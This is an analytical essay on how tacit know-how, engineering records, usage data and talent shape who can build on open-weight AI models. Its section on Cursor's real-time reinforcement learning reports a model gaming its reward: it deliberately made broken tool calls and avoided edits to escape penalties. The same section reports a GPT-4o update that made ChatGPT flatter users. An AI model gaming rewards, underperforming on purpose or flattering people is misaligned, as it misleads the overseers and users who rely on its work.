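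Missing know-how accounts for only part of these periods. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Britain had fewer resources and trouble getting skilled staff released from other work.

The interviews are more direct evidence. By the late 1980s designers had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but still said a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything a designer knows and had given up. Some designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience over simulation. But MacKenzie and Spinardi heard much the same from those who favoured a ban, and from the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to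 defend the programs.

The Nth Country Experiment is evidence on the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified material, and they succeeded. But they did not have to build the bomb, and most of the difficulties at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union came in building one.

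A copier therefore seems to learn from documents that the thing is possible and which approaches to skip, but still has much of the practical work to do. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme but makes it slower and more expensive, with more early failures. For someone with open weights, a delay can be nearly as bad as being stopped, since the model may be out of date by the time they acquire the missing knowledge.

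### Engineers' records of what goes wrong

Papers on AI models usually describe the run that worked. When Meta released OPT-175B, an open reproduction of GPT-3, in 2022, it also published the team's working logbook. The team trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service.

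Training also went wrong repeatedly. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, would suddenly rise sharply. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate and continue. They also tried a different training algorithm in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they changed back. They had no formula for how far to lower the rate or how long to wait for a recovery.

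Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a more recent and more deliberate record. It covers SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 384 Nvidia H100 chips, and explains how the team chose what to test before the main run and what broke during it. Training once slowed sharply because of how the storage system handled the data files. A bug in the code that splits matrices across chips also made the model learn worse without causing a crash. This second kind of fault is harder for a newcomer, who has no earlier run to compare with and may conclude that the recipe is bad.

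Both records are about training from scratch, which few people who download open weights will attempt, but similar problems come up in smaller jobs. The user who got Kimi K3 running on sixteen chips had to move a temporary folder off a shared disk, a step no official recipe mentioned.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. The company published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not the training data or the training code. Many groups tried to recreate the missing pieces, which makes R1 one of the best tests of how much a good paper leaves out.

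The basic effect was easy to reproduce. Within days, a small group at Berkeley released TinyZero, which used reinforcement learning to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30. The model began to check its own answers and try again, as DeepSeek had reported. However, the puzzle had only one kind of question, so this was far from a reproduction of R1.

Matching DeepSeek's scores took longer. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University describes its attempt in *DAPO* (2025). It applied GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek had published, to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same starting model. The team then found a series of corrections that raised the score to 50%:

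- Some attempts hit the length limit before they reached an answer, and the software counted them as failures even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving them out of the training signal raised the score from 30% to 36%.
- Three other adjustments, to how far each step could change the model, how it penalised long answers and how it weighted them, raised the score to 42%.
- If every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, GRPO learns nothing from it. Replacing such problems with others until each batch was full raised the score to 50%.

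Each of these changes is easy to understand once someone has written it down, and a careful reader could have predicted the last one from the formula for GRPO's advantage. Yet an experienced team with plenty of chips needed about two months after R1's release to find them all and publish them, after which anyone could copy the code.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild R1's whole pipeline in public. It completed its first stage in May 2025, four months after it began, with 350,000 checked examples of reasoning written by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model that matched one of DeepSeek's small versions of R1. The open weights therefore supplied a good part of what the paper had left out. A closed model's developer could have forbidden training on the model's output in its terms of use.

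OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) measured the same problem across a wider range of work. Agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. The papers' own authors helped write the marking schemes and notes clarifying points the papers had left unclear. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so that score is now of historical interest. On a subset of three papers, the best attempts by people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work. The human score is more informative, because even skilled people with the paper in front of them recovered less than half of the work in that time.

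The task is very different on CORE-Bench Hard, which supplies the code. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, solved more than three-quarters of the tasks there. That model was newer than any in *PaperBench*, so the two scores can't show exactly how much the code helped.

### Know-how that turned into text

Tacit knowledge does not have to stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and laboratories now buy it and train people to use it.

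Serving engines have followed a similar path. DeepSeek described its serving system in early 2025, outsiders had a comparable one running by May, and someone with the weights can now get much of the same result by updating a free program. Failed attempts also help, because people who can't reproduce a result start asking which steps matter. *Replication after Collins*, a study of how psychologists repeat one another's experiments, likewise found that replication makes researchers reflect on the skills they rely on.

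Chinese laboratories provide the strongest evidence that other teams can use published methods successfully. Moonshot built Kimi K2 in 2025 on a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in a detailed technical report. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. It is hard to see how the gap could be so short if only a few engineers in California had the crucial knowledge.

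This argument is limited because these laboratories employ many experienced engineers. Their record shows that a skilled team can start from published methods and work out the rest itself, but a hospital with two technicians can't. The laboratories also choose what to publish. DeepSeek, for instance, left several parts of its live system out of the serving framework it released.

In a few fields, even skilled teams can take many years to reproduce a result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western physicists did not repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses until 1999, some 20 years after the originals. The published record of machine learning contains no delay close to that long.

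### Can AI replace the missing engineer?

If a holder of open weights can't hire an experienced engineer, an AI agent might do some of the engineer's work. The best recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

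| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | | 25% |

The rates for longer work roughly doubled or more in seven months, so any judgement about what agents can't do may soon be out of date. Small teams also struggle to staff monitoring. Someone has to watch for jumps in the loss day and night, as Meta's engineers did for two months, and an agent can now do much of this.

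The 25% for serving code looks low next to the speed at which Claude ported kernels to AMD's chips. The likely reason is that automatic tests can check a kernel, while changes to a large live service have many side effects that no quick test covers. A small holder of model weights who runs a free engine would face fewer of these side effects than OpenAI does.

In other respects, the figures probably overstate what a small holder would get. OpenAI's researchers know which jobs suit an agent and how to describe them. Earlier in the autumn, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction. Defining those tasks well is part of the skill the holder lacks. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's September report, more than half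 of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. The work is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

Judging an agent's output may be the hardest part for a holder without an engineer. An agent that finishes half of its tasks is very useful to someone who can tell which half and redo the rest. Otherwise, the holder has to trust all of the work or none of it. Asking the same model to judge may not help, because models can favour their own output. The holder needs checks that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as a developer's published scores or Moonshot's kit for testing hosts.

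### Why code travels better than lasers

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one. A program also contains decisions that its author never thought to mention. The builders of the first TEA lasers placed the capacitor so that its wire was short, but they left this out of their article. In software, the equivalent of the short wire would have been a line in the file, and everyone who copied the file would have had it.

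A copy of a program is also easy to check. The volunteer who rewrote K3's chat template compared the new version with the original on 24,000 conversations. When a laser failed, its builder could only compare it with a working one by eye. The British group that built what seemed an exact copy never found out why it didn't work.

Software still depends on things outside the file. The chips differ, the training data may be missing, and the file doesn't list the settings its author tried and rejected. Anyone who copies Cursor's final chip programs avoids the inexact division that once made Cursor's training fail, but someone who adapts them to another chip could easily repeat the mistake.

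The cost of trying again probably matters most. Weapons designers had to rely on judgement partly because each nuclear test was so expensive. A programmer looking for the right harness settings can run 50 tasks on a small model for a few dollars, and someone training a small adapter can afford to fail several times, so both can replace a good deal of experience with trial and error. A training run that occupies a thousand chips for two months is more like a nuclear test, and engineers who have worked on such training runs before are much harder to replace.

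## Deployment records: usage data as a source of capability

A developer can publish weights, code and even the logs of failed training runs, but usage records come only from running a service that people use. A company can see which answers its users accept, change or complain about, and can train on those responses to improve the model. The same users then respond to the improved model, which provides data for the next round of training. Someone who downloads the weights gets what the developer had learned up to the release, but has no users to learn from afterwards.

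Cursor, whose Composer models began as Moonshot's open weights, has described its own loop in some detail.

### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If it is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

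Wrong suggestions distract people, so the company wanted the model to stay quiet more often. One solution is a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides unlikely suggestions. GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022, with a 15% threshold. Cursor used reinforcement learning to change the Tab model itself. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

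expected reward of showing a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but users were interrupted less. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number they ignored would fall from 75 to 54.

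### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's agent, takes many steps before a user reacts, so the signal is harder to read. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's servers give users the current checkpoint and record billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and the training system adjusts all the model's weights.
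3. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't become worse.
4. If it passes, it replaces the old one.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the new version and others the old one. Users of the new version kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures about its own product without starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error, but they suggest a small real gain. Twelve successive gains of 2.28% would compound to about 31%, but Cursor published only one comparison, so nobody outside the company knows whether the gains continue or shrink.

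During training, the model also learned ways to collect reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, the model began deliberately making broken calls to avoid the penalty. Cursor now counts such calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the edits, and the model could not lose reward for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

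Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, because a model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, while a user who wanted working code complains. This advantage depends on what users reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with their doubts and anger. The update included several changes, among them a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

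OpenAI's usual tests of the new model looked good, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. User approval is a weaker guide to the quality of advice than of code, because a programmer finds out fairly soon whether code works, while a person who wants advice may never learn that an agreeable answer was bad. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' ratings would run the same risk of rewarding agreeable but bad answers.

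### Why recorded or simulated users are a poor substitute

Developers usually train agents on simulated tasks. A simulated computer can be almost identical to a real one, but a simulated person is much harder to build. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions. After each of the agent's turns, a language model playing the user draws on the goals and corrections in the original session to decide whether to say nothing, ask a question, redirect the work, add a requirement or point to outside material. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users in a similar way from 89 sessions, 82 of them in English.

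Such simulators are useful for testing because every agent meets roughly the same user. But they can only repeat or adapt wishes that somebody recorded, and they don't capture what happens when a real user finds a week later that the agent's code is hard to maintain and deletes it.

Old records have another problem, which comes from the mathematics of the training method. To find out how to change the weights, the software estimates

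direction of improvement = average of [reward × ∇ log π(action)],

where π(action) is the probability that the model takes that action, and ∇ log π(action) is the change to the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The average has to cover actions drawn from the model now in training. Suppose an old version of Tab offered a certain kind of suggestion in half of all cases and the new version offers it in one case in twenty. The old records contain that kind ten times too often, and few examples of what the new model does instead. Each update therefore makes the previous data less suitable. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and collect fresh data for the next step, and it regards this speed as essential. Engineers can correct for old data to some extent, but the estimates become noisier.

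Outsiders can copy the software for this loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version built around Continue, a free coding plug-in. The modified plug-in reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab within ten seconds and a rejection otherwise. The team replaced GRPO with a different algorithm because GRPO compares several attempts at the same request, and a live request gets only one.

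The team had no users, so DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the completions from 0 to 10 instead. The score of an open model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the score of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. Because a language model judged the completions both in training and in the final test, some of the gain may come from learning to write what that judge scores highly.

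### How large can the advantage get?

It seems obvious that the company with the most users should pull further and further ahead. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the value of firm *i*'s product to a customer is

*s* + *f*(min{*N*, *N̄*}),

where *s* is what the product is worth without any usage data, *N* is the number of customers the firm has learned from, and *f* is what it gains from them. Beyond the limit *N̄*, more data adds nothing.

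Suppose a laboratory's product is worth 10 without usage data and at most 12 with it. A newcomer's product is worth 9 without data but up to 13 with it, because the newcomer learns better from data. The newcomer may therefore win by charging less than its costs while it learns, if it can afford the losses. Much depends on the shape of *f*, the curve relating usage data to product value, which nobody outside the companies has measured for coding agents.

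Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* lists conditions under which usage data gives a firm only a small advantage. One is that the product needs little data. Smart thermostats learn a household's habits quickly, so the first maker, Nest, soon had strong competitors. The advantage is also small when data matters little compared with the rest of the product, loses its relevance quickly, or has cheap substitutes, or when rivals can copy the improvements that come from it. It lasts longer where rare cases matter, as in self-driving cars, because a firm needs a lot of usage to encounter them.

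Coding agents have some features of each kind. Programmers keep bringing unusual problems, which favours the firm with the most users. But data for reinforcement learning goes stale within hours, so a steady flow of new records is more useful than a large stock of old ones, and a rival that attracted enough users could catch up quickly. Rivals can also copy some of what a closed model learned from its users by training on its answers (distillation), unless its developer prevents this.

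The economists also distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for all, from learning within one user's history. The second kind makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't help a firm win new ones. A firm that does both has the strongest position. Cursor is already considering versions of Composer for particular organisations.

### The forecast that closed laboratories will pull ahead

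Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that learning from people who use tools such as Claude Code and Codex at work is the first clear technical area where closed labs can dominate. He mentioned online reinforcement learning on user feedback only as a possibility.

In the same article he admits being surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown since mid-2025, given how much more computing power their developers have. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose by about a month, which fits his forecast slightly better. This evidence counts against a large effect so far but cannot rule one out. The lag is measured with benchmarks, and usage data should help most with what benchmarks leave out, such as guessing what a vague request means. The practice is also recent. A closed laboratory could have a better loop than Cursor's and not disclose it, or could have found that such a loop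 adds little.

### Records that anyone can download

Open-weight holders can get some usage data for free. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who had installed a free logging tool and published their sessions. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts, and about 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote remained in the users' saved work. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. A developer would want to learn from such corrections, though people who publish their sessions are not typical users.

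*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) draws on a larger source. GitHub shows the full records of its cloud agents on public projects, so the researchers could gather 635,886 sessions, grouped into 363,624 tasks, without asking anyone to install anything. The records include prompts, reasoning, tool calls and failures, and the licence lets anyone reuse them with credit. Microsoft's researchers studied 13.5 million conversations, about 37 times the number of tasks in *AgentLogs*, but published only summary statistics.

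A holder who wants to train on these records faces several problems:

- Claude models ran at least 56% of the AgentLogs sessions and GPT models 17.5%, while Kimi ran 0.1% or less. A K3 user would be training on another model's behaviour, which is useful for imitation but not for the kind of learning that needs the model's own attempts.
- The outcome is often impossible to check. Wu and colleagues could turn only 109 of 11,260 shared sessions into tasks with a testable result, or one in 103. Their filters were deliberately strict. At the same rate, AgentLogs would yield about 3,500.
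- The records cover programming on public projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined SWE-chat with histories that programmers had exported from another tool and reached 20,574 sessions, still all from public code. Nothing here would help with referral letters.

The hospital's own records may be worth more to it than any of these. Suppose its agent sorts 100 letters each working day and a clerk moves the misplaced ones. Within two weeks the hospital would have the 1,000 marked letters it needs for a reasonably precise test, and within a year about 25,000 to train on. These letters would come from its own model and its own work. In one experiment, fewer than 100 successful runs were enough to improve a small model. But a busy clerk may leave a wrong decision uncorrected, so somebody would have to check a sample of the unmoved letters.

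Governments could require large companies to share their usage data. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, warn that this can hurt customers, because a firm that expects to have to share its data has less reason to attract users early with low prices.

### Where the records go

Developers of open weights can also use deployment data to improve their systems. DeepSeek's free agent software, DeepSeek Harness, had 1.54 million daily users in the week to 4 November 2026, up from 271,000 five weeks earlier. They used about 92 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026). That is around 60 million per user per day, probably mostly history that the harness resends with every call. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) notes that the count covers people who connect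 to DeepSeek's own servers.

Anyone can copy the harness, but who gets the usage records depends on where the model runs. If someone connects the harness to weights on a local machine, DeepSeek receives no requests to learn from, and if they rent the model from another host, that host gets the records. Moonshot, which offers Kimi Code and hosts its own models, is in a similar position. Neither company's user numbers show whether it trains on this traffic. If either does, people who download its next weights will get part of the benefit but not the data.

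Usage records can also change owners when a company is sold. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The $60 billion price covers a popular product, its staff and its revenue as well as its data, so we can't infer from it what the data alone are worth. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that the two companies had already trained together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of programmers working with agents. Cursor left CursorBench out of its results because an old copy of its own code had got into the training data by mistake.

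According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies, found the wording of the training clause unchanged in September, after a laboratory had taken over Cursor.

Customers cannot easily check such promises. In July, before the purchase was complete, a security researcher found that SpaceX's own coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading whole projects. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a test in which Grok Build sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised to delete everything. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* later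 reported a separate inquiry inside Cursor, but the inquiry is not evidence that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

Cursor also became less independent of any one laboratory. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, because it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. On 1 December, Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that the product had taken the name of SpaceX's assistant. A programmer who dislikes the change can keep her future records by moving to a free harness and an open model on a server she controls, but she can't take back what her earlier sessions contributed to Grok's weights.

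## Surveys and usage statistics: where engineers work and open models are used

A holder of open weights who has no experienced engineer can try to hire one, so it matters where such engineers train and work. None of the main statistics counts the people who can serve or fine-tune an open model. Most count published researchers, who are much easier to find. Statistics on open models have a similar weakness, because they tend to cover downloads and purchased tokens, which are easier to count than working installations.

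### Where AI researchers study and work

The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It samples researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats this group as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. The table shows results for two years, which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) summarise for the Carnegie Endowment in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

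| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half |

According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist has since made a similar count for the 2025 conference and found that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. The 2019 figure matches MacroPolo's, so both counts probably measure first degrees. If so, most of the rise came before 2022.

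Sheehan and Zhuang also tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The study covers only people who were already in the United States in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start, though they call the evidence limited.

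One of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. He counts as only one departure in a hundred, but his company made K3. DeepSeek relied less on people trained abroad. Rogelberg (2026) cites a study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers, which found that about a quarter had studied in the United States and that most of them had returned to China.

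Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader count, from the data company Zeki, of people with visible AI output such as papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The data leave out China, so they can't be used to measure the American lead over its main rival. They do indicate that the lead is growing more slowly, because the net inflow of such people to the United States fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both twelve-month averages.

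### The engineers these counts miss

Engineers who keep serving clusters running may never publish a paper, so they appear in few of these figures. Industry also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited AI publications in Stanford HAI's yearly lists, falling from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable new models grew.

The best-known researchers have long been moving to those companies. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to those firms more strongly than a move to a university. If these people publish less after they move, a count of authors will miss them just as they start working on large systems.

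GitHub, where programmers share code and can star projects they like, offers a measure closer to engineering. By 2025, AI projects from the United States had collected 30.0 million stars, those from Europe 13.0 million, those from China 9.0 million and those from India 2.5 million, according to Stanford HAI. Stars indicate where people write popular tools, but they are weak evidence of who can operate them, because anyone in the world can use the code.

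### What a download shows

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of open-model downloads. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To limit the effect of automated downloads, it counts at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, only downloads of models less than a year old.

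In the last year of the data, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads, ahead of those from American developers at 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14%. Unaffiliated individuals (33.8%) and international or online groups (23.8%) had the largest shares. These percentages are based on who uploaded each model, so they don't show where the people who downloaded it live or work.

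Simple download counts also hide where many of the models came from. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads count toward the volunteer's total. Three groups that repackage other people's models had more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest, with 16.4%, supplies files for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models on people's own computers.

Most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up about 0.2 gigabytes. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 7,000 times that size. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters. From 2023 to 2025 the average grew 25-fold, while the median grew 25%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a few well-equipped users have moved to very large models while typical developers are still short of computing power.

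Download counts don't measure deployment either. A hosting company might download K3 once and serve it to 100,000 people. An automatic test that fetches a tiny model every day adds 365 downloads a year without anyone using the model. For example, the tests for the serving engine vLLM regularly download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that few people use for anything else. Longpre and colleagues filter out much of this traffic and still regard downloads as at best a proxy for use.

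Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, agrees that the data are noisy but finds that almost every other measure of adoption follows the same trends, especially in comparisons of China and the United States. He also notes that many organisations set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, so a single download may represent years of use.

### What a purchased token shows

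OpenRouter sells developers access to hundreds of models from many hosts and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the total was 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. Chinese models have led American ones every week since the spring.

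| Week | All models | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion |

The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The November national totals covered only the nine most-used models, which left out about 80 trillion tokens. Even if all of those tokens had gone to American models, the Chinese total would still have been higher. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 65 trillion tokens, or 31% of all traffic.

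These figures reflect volume more than value. A wasteful harness raises the total without doing more work. Price also matters, since at April's prices a dollar bought about 90 times as many output tokens from DeepSeek's V4 Flash as from Anthropic's leading model. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that Claude models took the largest share of spending in most kinds of task. In code writing, Claude Opus 5.5 had 22% of spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 10.1%, and the DeepSeek model that led in tokens had 5.2%.

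OpenRouter notes in its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) that the data cover only traffic through its own service, which excludes developers' direct sales, large cloud companies' services, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter to measure open models because its users are a limited group and its traffic leans towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere. They cite an earlier estimate that closed models had 80% of all usage and 95% of revenue. OpenRouter's rankings could therefore be accurate for its own customers but unrepresentative of the whole market.

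Token counts are good evidence that people find open models useful, but buying tokens takes no skill in serving models. A programmer who rents K3 and the engineers who serve it for the host both appear in these statistics only as tokens. The statistics don't include a hospital that runs a small model on its own computer.

### Where people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in each of 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which starts with anonymous usage records from Microsoft's products and adjusts them for access to devices and for use on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that the records are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the estimates for China, which makes most of the leading open models, are among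 the less certain.

The share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second. In the second quarter it was 28.8% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The estimates count people the same way whether they use ChatGPT or a chatbot built on Qwen, so they can't show where open models are used. They are still useful for comparing use with expertise. The table sets Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 beside Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors in 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives the American user share, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the other three.

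| Country | Share of working-age people using AI | AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 28.4 |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 109.5 |
| France | 47.8% | 27.5 |
| United States | 31.3% | 64.8 |

The United Arab Emirates has more than twice the American rate of AI use but less than half as many authors and inventors per capita. Singapore is high on both measures. These four countries show that a country can use a great deal of AI without having many people who build it, though they are too few to establish a general pattern.

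### Public projects that adapt open models

Some governments and universities want more than access. Lambert expects nations to turn to open models as the only way to start on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself.

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first versions from scratch, then switched to further training open-weight models from Meta, Google and later Alibaba. For the third version, it trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on about 200 billion more tokens, roughly 1.3% of the 15.1 trillion that the Emirati university behind K2-Horizon used to pre-train its largest model.

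In Japan, the Swallow project at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and a national research institute trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Japanese web text. The model's results on Japanese tasks kept improving as the researchers added data, up to 100 billion tokens.

Open weights saved both projects most of the cost of pre-training, but it is less clear that they reduced the skill needed. Training a model on this much new text usually takes full fine-tuning on a cluster of chips, and AI Singapore's engineers already had practice from training their own models. A country without such a team could download the same weights and still be unable to do this work, though it could use the finished SEA-LION models.

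Switzerland's Apertus project and the Emirati team behind K2-Horizon instead trained from scratch and released their code along with the weights. Releases that other public teams can learn from in this way now make up a smaller share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

### Has skill spread, or mainly use?

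A direct measure of operating ability would count the organisations that run or retrain a large open model on chips they control. None of these sources provides that count, so operating ability has to be estimated indirectly.

Most of the surveys and statistics suggest that people are using open models. OpenRouter's traffic grew 29-fold in a year, and all of it came from customers who had someone else run the models. Many downloads are of small models in ready-made packages. Companies also rely on a few sources of expertise. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Qwen because they perform well and cost little, but few are likely to do as much retraining as Cursor did.

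There are also signs that skill has spread. Compressed models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and models adapted with methods such as LoRA rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. Volunteers and small companies do much of this work. Models from unaffiliated individuals accounted for about 17% of downloads before 2023 and 39% in 2025, so people outside large companies are making models that others want. Each publisher of a compressed model spares thousands of users from learning compression, which spreads the use of open models more than the skill of compressing them.

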